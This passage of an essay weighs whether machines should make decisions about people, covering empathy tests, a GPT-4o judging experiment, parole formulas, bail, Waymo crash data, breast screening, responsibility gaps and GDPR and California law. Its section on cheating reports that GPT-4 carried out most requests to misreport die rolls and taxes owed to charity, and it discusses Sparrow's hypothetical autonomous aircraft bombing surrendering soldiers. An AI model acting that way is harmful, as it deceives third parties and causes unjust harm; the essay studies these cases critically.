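Buchanan found the moral premise hard to apply, because treating people as anonymous is sometimes desirable, as in an election. He also warned that the view, taken to extremes, would mean preferring the worst human decision maker to the best possible program. The second premise is also weak because nobody "fully" understands another person's problems. A defender of the argument would therefore also have to explain how much understanding is enough and why no machine could reach that point.

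John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was more hostile. In a draft review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, and that the book, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology. He also attributed some of the book's politics to the new left. Weizenbaum called this "argument by irrelevant political association". Much of their exchange concerns politics and manners.

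McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, rejects the idea that a difference in experience prevents a computer from understanding humans. He gives the counterexample of people who are both deaf and blind, who can develop views of the world "surprisingly similar" to everyone else's. Nagel had used a similar example to make a different point, that he had no access to the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth. If both are right, a person can come to understand other people's world without sharing much of their experience.

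The example doesn't fully support McCarthy's argument, however. A deaf-blind child has hands, gets hungry and grows up among people who treat her as a human being, so she has both the body and the human upbringing that Weizenbaum thought necessary. A language model has neither, but it has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who had both. In effect, Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed about how much human knowledge can be conveyed in writing, and in 1976 they had no machine with which to test this.

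Weizenbaum objected to computer psychotherapy because he feared that patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects, an objection that applies however much the machine understands. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders while doing terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that an operation that destroys essential parts of a personality cures nobody. He thought it too early to build a computer therapist, but wanted to debate whether trying would be immoral if researchers tested for benefits and side effects with medicine's usual precautions. Such tests might well detect harm to a patient's self-image, but probably not harm to a whole culture's idea of what a human being is, which worried Weizenbaum at least as much.

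### Whether good decisions require a human life

Anyone who concludes from any of these claims that machines make bad decisions about people must also assume that making good ones requires having lived as a person. This assumption usually goes unstated.

A male obstetrician has never been pregnant, but there is little reason to think he is worse at judging when a labour needs a caesarean than an otherwise equal colleague who has given birth. He can learn from measurements, earlier births and what his patients tell him. This is evidence against the premise that good decisions require the relevant experience. Experience may matter more when he has to decide how seriously to take a woman who says her pain is unbearable, though he has felt pain of his own. A defender of the premise can therefore weaken it to require that the decision maker has lived a human life, but not necessarily a similar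 one.

A judge who was never poor meets that weaker condition and can still go wrong. She may think a tenant careless for missing a hearing because it does not occur to her that he would have had to spend his food money on the bus fare. Someone who had been poor would have known to ask. That is an advantage, since people seldom look for facts they don't know they are missing. But the judge's mistake was about a fact, which the tenant or his lawyer could have told her. A machine trained on thousands of tenants' accounts might also have the information about bus fares that she lacks.

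Having had the same experience can even make a person less sympathetic. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, found that people who had endured a hardship such as bullying or unemployment judged someone who failed to cope with it more harshly than people who had never faced it did. A judge who grew up poor might have less sympathy for someone who couldn't pay the fare, because she always managed to pay it herself.

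Suppose a system predicts grief accurately but feels none, and an employer uses it to decide how much leave bereaved staff need. If the predictions are right and the employer wants to help, the staff will get suitable leave, and it is hard to see how the decision would be better if the system felt sorrow. But the prediction doesn't determine how it is used, and a ruthless employer could use it to find the week in which a widow is least likely to resist a pay cut. A person who has grieved may have some motive to be kind, but somebody has to give the machine its aim, so Wiener's worry about badly specified purposes applies again.

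Bereaved people may also want company, which a forecast can't provide. That doesn't matter in a decision about leave, but it would be a serious fault in a letter of condolence. The hidden premise is therefore false as a general rule about decisions, though it is much more plausible when another person's feeling is part of what someone wants.

### Tests of emotional intelligence and empathy

Tests of emotional intelligence bear most directly on prediction. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests that psychologists use on people. In a typical question, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it, and the test taker must pick Michael's most effective response. The best answer is to talk to his superior, and the worse ones include silent resentment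 and stealing an idea in return. The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for people in earlier studies of the same tests. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which the 467 people in the follow-up studies found about as hard as the originals.

These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are generally more capable. The results are strong evidence that machines can predict feelings at least to some extent. They are weaker evidence about real decisions, because each question sets out the relevant facts in a few sentences and supplies the options, whereas a friend asking for advice leaves things out. A model can also learn which responses psychologists recommend without being able to tell how a particular person will react. The scores are not evidence about whether a model experiences anything, and Searle would say that the models, like the man in his Chinese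 room, can give good answers without understanding them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, of how people react to empathy from a machine. Language models wrote the replies to people's emotional experiences, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Participants who believed this rated the replies as more empathic and supportive. Even a suspicion that the supposed human had used AI lowered the ratings. The human label made the most difference for replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

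AI wrote the replies under both labels, so the gap reflects what people believe about the sender, not how well the machine predicted feelings. Most likely, they believe that a machine has no experience behind its words. The ratings don't show that this belief is true, but they support the limited version of the hidden premise, since the gap was largest when people wanted someone to feel with them.

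Outside judges may care less about the source of a reply. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert human crisis responders*, had 556 people rate written replies to other people's troubles. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis workers, even when they knew which were which. These raters had no troubles of their own at stake, and it is easy to admire the wording of a message meant for someone else. Still, the result suggests that labelling a reply as AI-written removes some of its value but not all of it.

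### A model and 31 judges

Feelings can also affect a decision by swaying the person who makes it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each participant decided an appeal in one of four versions of an international war crimes case. The versions differed in whether the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

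| | Moved by precedent | Moved by sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | No | Yes |
| Law students | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No |

Posner and Saran also tried prompts to make GPT-4o judge more like the human judges, without success. They call the model a formalist, meaning it applies the law as written and sets other considerations aside.

The experiment is weak evidence about prediction, because GPT-4o may have recognised that one defendant was more sympathetic and given this no weight, as the law formally requires of a judge. It also does not show that the model was indifferent because it has never lived as a person. The students' decisions followed the same pattern as the model's, so a human body and upbringing were not enough to make them respond to sympathy as the judges did. Years on the bench may partly explain this difference, though judges and students differ in other ways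 too.

Whether sympathy improved the judges' decisions is a separate question. A Washington Post article, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says that the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom, and that the two may be the same. Sympathy might lead a judge to notice that a rule produces an unjust result for a particular defendant. But it would also favour a defendant whose lawyer is good at making him likeable, and harm an innocent one with a cold manner.

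Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them. Their experiment alone doesn't justify that conclusion. It involved one unusual case, a small group of judges and a model from 2024. It also measured how much each factor influenced a decision, without any independent standard for which decision was right.

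## Competence: the case for letting machines decide

Many decisions, unlike the appeal in Posner and Saran's experiment, have a result that shows whether they were right. A prisoner released on parole either commits another crime or doesn't, and a radiologist who clears a patient turns out to be right or wrong. Researchers can count the mistakes that people and machines make in such decisions, and the counts support an argument for delegation:

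1. When a decision affects other people, it should go to whoever will do them the least harm through mistakes.
2. In some kinds of decision, machines' mistakes do less harm than people's.
3. So machines should make those decisions, and keeping a human in charge leaves some people harmed who could have been spared.

The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan describe the poor record of human judgment in American criminal courts. Judges differ widely in how they treat similar defendants, and individual judges are inconsistent from day to day. They also release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. These mistakes harm other people. A harmless defendant may lose his job while in jail, or a dangerous one may go free and rob somebody. Even if people are entitled to make mistakes about their own careers and marriages, that doesn't entitle a judge to make mistakes about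 other people's lives.

When people refuse a better decision maker, the victims are hard to identify, because nobody can name the pedestrian whom a safer driver would not have hit. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue similarly that robots could fight more lawfully than soldiers.

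### Formulas against experts

Evidence for the second premise goes back almost a century. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether specialists or formulas are better at predicting what people will do. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers and required both sides to work from the same information. Meehl thought specialists were indispensable for open-ended questions.

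The earliest study he found concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner on 21 factors, giving a point for each favourable one, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared a pass mark of ten points with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists.

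| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's formula | 86% | 51% |

The formula did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both counts, even though it made a prediction for every man and the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". It was still wrong about nearly half of the men it marked as likely violators.

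Recht also reports two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 predictions. Formulas were at least about five percentage points more accurate in 46 per cent of them, experts were clearly better in under 6 per cent, and the two were close in the rest. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52 per cent of them and experts in 10 per cent. The safest reading is that formulas are seldom worse than experts, which is a good argument for using them where they are also cheaper.

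Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from the way researchers keep score. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. A forecaster who sees only the files has no basis for telling the men apart, so he must give them all the same probability, *p*. A common measure called the Brier score squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the man reoffends and 0 if he doesn't. Lower scores are better:

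Average score = 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*²

The average score is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, the group's rate of reoffending. A forecaster who says 0.5 scores 0.25. Recht shows that under any such scoring rule the best forecast depends only on the group's rate and the rule, so nobody who sees the same files can do better on average than a statistician who knows the rates.

An expert can beat a formula by knowing something the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A formula without that fact will predict that he goes. Meehl accepted that experts may notice such things, but he wanted to count how often they are right when they claim to have found an exception. He thought people should ignore them if they do worse than the formula even in those cases.

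Recht objects that for the person affected, the individual result matters more than the average. This objection is weak on its own, because a less accurate method gets more individual cases wrong. His stronger objection is that formulas assume the future will be like the past. They lose accuracy as populations change, yet some medical risk scores stay in use for decades.

### Bail, driving and breast screening

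Bail is a natural test for modern methods, because American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial, and the decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on past cases and compared its choices with the judges'. In one simulation, the program could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

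Those are results on paper, whereas driverless cars have a record on real roads. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove without a human driver, up to September 2025, with human driving in 2023 in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They adjusted the human crash rates to match where and when the robotaxis drove, since driving after midnight is much more dangerous than average.

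| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| An airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

Waymo did the study itself, although its *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) says that the company's new research on time and location passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026),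 puts the reduction at 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the machine's advantage. TechSpot, a technology news site, points out that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's cars also had no passengers for nearly half their miles in the IIHS study, so nobody inside could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures this effect across several companies' driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the human drivers' crashes in the comparison and 28 per cent of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when the car was occupied. Jang concludes that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars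 ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, which the lack of passengers can't explain.

Breast screening has gone further, with a randomised trial. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme either to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies funded the trial.

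The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a trial in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, and did 44 per cent less reading. False positives did not rise significantly. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that radiologists had missed, were 12 per cent less common with AI. That difference was too small to show that AI support was better on this measure, but the trial was designed to show only that it was no worse.

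In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan. The software advised on what the scan contained and took over only the decision about whether a second radiologist would look. The trial is therefore good evidence for delegating that decision, but it didn't test what would happen if no radiologist looked, or how well people check machines in other settings.

### From better predictions to better decisions

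An accurate prediction is only part of a good decision. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) observes that comparing yes-or-no predictions of illness by specialists and formulas reveals little about how well either estimates its probability. A doctor needs that probability to decide what to do. If a patient has a 10 per cent chance of cancer, "no cancer" is the best yes-or-no prediction, but sending her home without a biopsy could be a terrible decision.

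Bail has a further difficulty, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant will offend on release only if a judge releases him. Suppose two men have identical files, but one arrives with a supportive family and the other threatens a witness in the corridor. The judge releases the first and jails the second. A program trained on released defendants has data only on the first man's good behaviour, so it may rate the second as equally safe. It could then appear to outperform the judge by releasing people the judge had good reason to jail.

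Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers know how all 90 of the lenient judge's defendants behaved after release. They can have the program pick the ten riskiest to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If the program's group commits fewer crimes, the program has chosen better than the strict judge, and the researchers haven't had to guess how any jailed person would have behaved. But this works only when the program jails more people than the lenient judge did. To estimate what would happen if it released people whom judges had jailed, as in the simulation above, researchers have to make assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

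The other two cases suffer less from this problem. Waymo has to report its cars' injury crashes whether or not anyone expected them. In screening, a cancer that radiologists miss usually becomes apparent later, so the MASAI researchers kept counting cancers after the screening was over.

Even a program with complete data can predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from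 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Better forecasts of cost would not have solved the problem, because cost was the wrong target. The software also affected millions of patients, whereas a single prejudiced doctor harms only her own. But the researchers could find the mistake and recommend a specific fix, which is hard to do for thousands of doctors who each make slightly different mistakes.

### When fewer errors do more harm

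A machine can also make fewer errors than a person and still do more harm. Suppose a person and a machine each decide the same 1,000 cases, and a severe error does ten times as much harm as a minor one.

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | All errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 + (10 × 20) = 280 |
| Machine | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 + (10 × 40) = 440 |

The machine is right in 92 per cent of cases and the human in 90 per cent, but the machine's errors can do over 50 per cent more harm, depending on how much worse a severe error is than a minor one. In 1,000 cases, the human makes 80 minor errors and 20 severe ones, while the machine makes 40 of each. If a severe error counts *w* times as much as a minor one, the human's total harm is 80 + 20*w* and the machine's is 40 + 40*w*. The machine therefore does less harm only if a severe error is less than twice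 as bad as a minor one.

Driverless cars seem to show the opposite pattern. Waymo's own figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. If those figures are right, giving more weight to severe crashes only strengthens the case for the cars. The weighting matters much more in bail decisions, where one kind of error jails a person who would have done no harm and the other releases a person who goes on to hurt someone. A program that jails more people makes more errors of the first kind and fewer of the second. Kleinberg and colleagues also recognise that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequality, which a program that predicts a single outcome does not account for.

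Supporters of delegation can reply that judges weigh these errors too, and rarely say how. Once someone has chosen a weight, engineers can build it into a program and test whether the program follows it, which is hard to do with a judge. This is an advantage of machines, but somebody still has to choose the weight. If nobody else does, the engineers effectively choose it when they set the risk score at which the program recommends jail.

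A patient can say how many false alarms she would accept to avoid one missed cancer, and a clinic could take her answer into account. A bail court has to consider both the defendant and the people he might hurt, who would probably give different answers. With better data, the court could estimate how many harmless people it must jail to prevent one assault. People would still disagree about how many is too many, and about whether judges, legislators or the software's developers should decide.

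## Responsibility: who answers for a machine's decision, and the right to be judged by a person

Even the safest machine makes some mistakes, and the people it harms will usually want somebody to answer for them. If a radiologist carelessly misses a tumour, the patient can sue her or ask a regulator to stop her practising. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine that learns makes the mistake, there may be nobody to hold to account. He called this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm caused by a machine for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, sets out his argument roughly as follows:

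1. If people cannot control an action, they are not responsible for it or its consequences.
2. The people who build, program and operate an autonomous machine cannot control what it does.
3. So those people are not responsible for what it does.

The second premise recalls Wiener's worry about speed. Learning machines also weigh too many interacting variables for anyone to follow. Matthias did not conclude that the machine is responsible instead. Berber notes that few philosophers would, because today's systems seem to lack intentions, consciousness and the ability to reflect on themselves.

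Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could choose wrongly, and the commander's orders did not determine its choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

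### What counts as control

A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits somebody, but people still blame him because he could have chosen not to drive. People usually have that kind of earlier control over machines too, since somebody decided where to use the machine and switched it on. Nobody controls the particular acts of a learning machine, but if responsibility required that kind of control, the drunk driver would be blameless too. Matthias's premises are that responsibility requires control and that nobody has control over a learning machine. His argument needs "control" to mean the same thing in both, and on either meaning one of them looks false.

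He could reply that the driver knows the effects of alcohol, whereas a hospital may not know that its software fails on patients with a certain implant. The theory of responsibility behind his first premise, which its proponents trace back to Aristotle, requires people to know the relevant facts. But the hospital knows that the software will fail on some patients, and it can test to find out which ones. It seems fair to hold the hospital responsible for the failures it knew about and for those it should have looked for.

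The law of war already holds people responsible for acts they did not directly control. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine of command responsibility counts against a strict reading of the first premise, but it is hard to extend to machines. It applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which usually requires intent. Commanders also control soldiers partly through the threat of punishment, which has no effect on a machine. And an officer may have no reason to suspect a weapon that behaved well in every test.

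Product liability avoids some of these problems because it does not require fault. In many countries, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if nobody at the company was careless. A 2024 EU directive extends this rule to software, including AI, for products that reach the market from December 2026. Such laws can get victims compensated, but they don't settle whether anyone deserves blame. The victim also has to show that the product was defective, and one crash doesn't necessarily prove a defect in a self-driving car that crashes less often than human drivers do.

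A broader answer is that whoever deploys a machine accepts its risks, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will go astray. Sparrow objected that a weapon that chooses its own targets is different from a stray shell, and that blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. But autonomy alone doesn't excuse the person who deployed the weapon. The owner of a dangerous dog has to answer for its bites, even though the dog chooses whom to bite.

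That leaves cases where deploying the machine was reasonable. Suppose a hospital adopts software that misses fewer cancers than its radiologists and monitors it properly, but the software still misses one woman's tumour. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong, but the same can be true when a careful radiologist misses a tumour, and most people would call that a misfortune. Sparrow's example is harder, because a pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal. If an autonomous aircraft did it despite sensible orders and thorough testing, it would be a terrible wrong for which nobody was to blame. This is the most convincing kind of responsibility gap, though it is much narrower than the one Matthias described.

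Berber's more practical worry is that people will stop looking for a culprit. A banker who refuses a loan can say he followed a system better than himself. The engineers can say they built something less error-prone than a banker, and the legislators can say they approved it for that reason. So many people contributed that each can feel their own part made no difference. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it was familiar from governments and large companies long before anyone applied it to AI. The problem does not show that nobody is responsible, but it is a good reason to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong.

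### Blaming the nearest person

Institutions sometimes blame the wrong person for a machine's failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung worried that people placed in the loop could become "largely totemic humans" whose main role is to take the blame.

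In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and its own software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her case does not fit Elish's idea perfectly, because she could probably have braked if she had been watching the road. But it is hard to justify charging only her when Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a car and rarely having to intervene.

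### Cheating through a machine

Matthias assumed that people lose control over machines without wanting to. People might also choose a machine because it lets them avoid responsibility. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a task psychologists often use to measure cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and were to report each one, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, and always reporting a 6 would earn 60.

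In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule that fixed what the machine would report for each number. Others chose whether to train it on examples from an honest reporter, an occasional cheat or someone who reported only sixes. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

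| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could decline it. About half of them used it, and they were honest at almost the same rates as people in the first experiment. The researchers had expected more cheating with the training examples and the dial, because neither requires a person to spell out the lie. Honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

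The figure for the dial may exaggerate how many people set out to cheat, because the dial had seven settings and people often avoid the ends of a scale. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated this way did so to the fullest extent, so most chose a setting between full honesty and full cheating. But the result held when the researchers changed the labels, and when they compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into categories.

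The experiment also casts doubt on Matthias's first premise. Someone who turned the dial to profit did not control which numbers the machine reported, but it would be odd to say she had no responsibility for the lies that earned her the money. People could not easily plead ignorance either, because when the researchers showed the training examples to a separate group, most of the group correctly predicted what a machine trained on each set would do. Companies can set vague goals too. Köbis and colleagues mention rental-pricing software marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker in 2024.

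A human subordinate can refuse an order, and the researchers also tested whether a machine would. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. Human agents carried out 42 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though they could earn a bonus for complying, whereas GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In a second task, people had to declare earnings on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61 per cent.

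Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced compliance more than any other safeguard tested, including general reminders about honesty. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems. The findings about the dial and the training examples should stay relevant for longer, because they concern what people ask for. They show that people cheat more through some machines than when they act themselves, but not that people cheat more through a machine than through another person. The stakes were only a few cents, although the die-roll task has predicted real behaviour such as fare-dodging.

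### Whether a correct verdict can wrong someone

So far the complaint has been about harmful mistakes and dishonest reports. Some philosophers think that a machine can wrong the person it judges even when its verdict is correct. Critics of autonomous weapons say something similar about the dignity of people whom machines kill. Susienka makes the case for judges and doctors, who already have duties to the particular people in front of them. Her argument runs roughly like this:

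1. When someone with such a duty makes a decision that could change a person's life, the person is owed recognition as an equal, by somebody who appreciates what the decision means for them.
2. A machine cannot give this recognition, because it cannot take responsibility and does not share human vulnerability.
3. So handing the decision to a machine wrongs the person, even if a human expert would have decided the same way.

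Susienka argues that someone must "bear the moral weight" of a decision. A judge who sends a man to prison for life should have to face what she is doing to him, and reading out a computer's sentence does not make her do so. Susienka also argues that the man deserves a judgment about his own case rather than a report on people who resemble him in a few respects. Susienka thinks the judge loses something too, because having to apply a harsh law in person makes her more likely to ask whether it should change.

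The complaint that nobody listened or gave reasons is easier to answer. A machine can take a defendant's written account as input, change its answer accordingly, and print reasons. Those reasons may not describe what produced the verdict, but the same is true of a judge's written reasons. Human judges also rely on generalisations, such as the belief that people with steady jobs turn up for trial. The argument for a human judge is stronger when it rests on recognition by another person, for the same reason that a letter of condolence from a machine disappoints people.

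However, human institutions often fail to give recognition. A magistrate who gets through fifty cases in a morning may hardly look at the people she fines. Susienka could reply that the magistrate ought to look at them, and that a machine removes even the possibility. But a defendant might reasonably give up a little recognition for a better chance of a correct verdict, particularly if he is innocent. Susienka's argument shows that a machine's decision can involve a loss that accuracy figures leave out, but not that this loss always outweighs the benefit of fewer wrongful convictions.

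In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to a human decision. He examines the main justifications for one, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the demand for individual treatment. He concludes that none of them supports a general right, partly because human decisions often have the same faults. Instead, he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A system is well calibrated when its predictions match outcomes. For example, about 20 per cent of the people it gives a 20 per cent risk of reoffending go on to reoffend.

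Huq's proposal would help a defendant whom a biased program rates as too dangerous, whereas a human signature on the program's score would not. But calibration is a property of groups, so a program can be perfectly calibrated and still have no information about what separates one prisoner from another, as with the identical files in Recht's example. Someone with an unusual history would still want a person, or at least a different procedure, to take account of what the program left out.

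### What the law requires of the human

European law includes a limited version of the right that Huq rejects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In their guidance, EU regulators say that the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that a token review is not enough.

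A firm could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. The *SCHUFA* case of December 2023 made this harder. A German woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have had little protection, since the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling addresses the problem of many hands in law by putting duties on the agency even though somebody else signs the refusal. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, the court added that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex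 formula is not enough.

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting firms use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The proposal is part of the package described in Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. EU governments agreed a position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times's *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its position too. Article 22 remains as it is until Parliament and the governments agree on a text. The EU AI Act has separate rules on human oversight.

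California has gone further on dismissals, but its law covers much less. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the human cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

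| | GDPR Article 22, after *SCHUFA* | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Discipline and dismissal of employees |
| Heavy reliance on a machine | Can count as a solely automated decision, which needs an exception | Lawful if a human corroborates the result |
| The human's task | To intervene on request, with power to change the result | To corroborate the output before the employer acts on it |
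| What the affected person can get | A chance to respond and contest, and an explanation | A notice, a person to contact and a description of their own data |

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. HR Dive reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on firms using even harmless tools. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The new law therefore doesn't protect a delivery driver who works as a contractor if an app's software drops him.

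How much the law protects employees will depend largely on two words, "primarily" and "corroborate". National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute does not define primary reliance and predicts that the courts will have to. The burden of proof helps the worker, because once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is only $500 per violation, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. It falls on the employer rather than the reviewer, so the reviewer is less likely to become a moral crumple zone.

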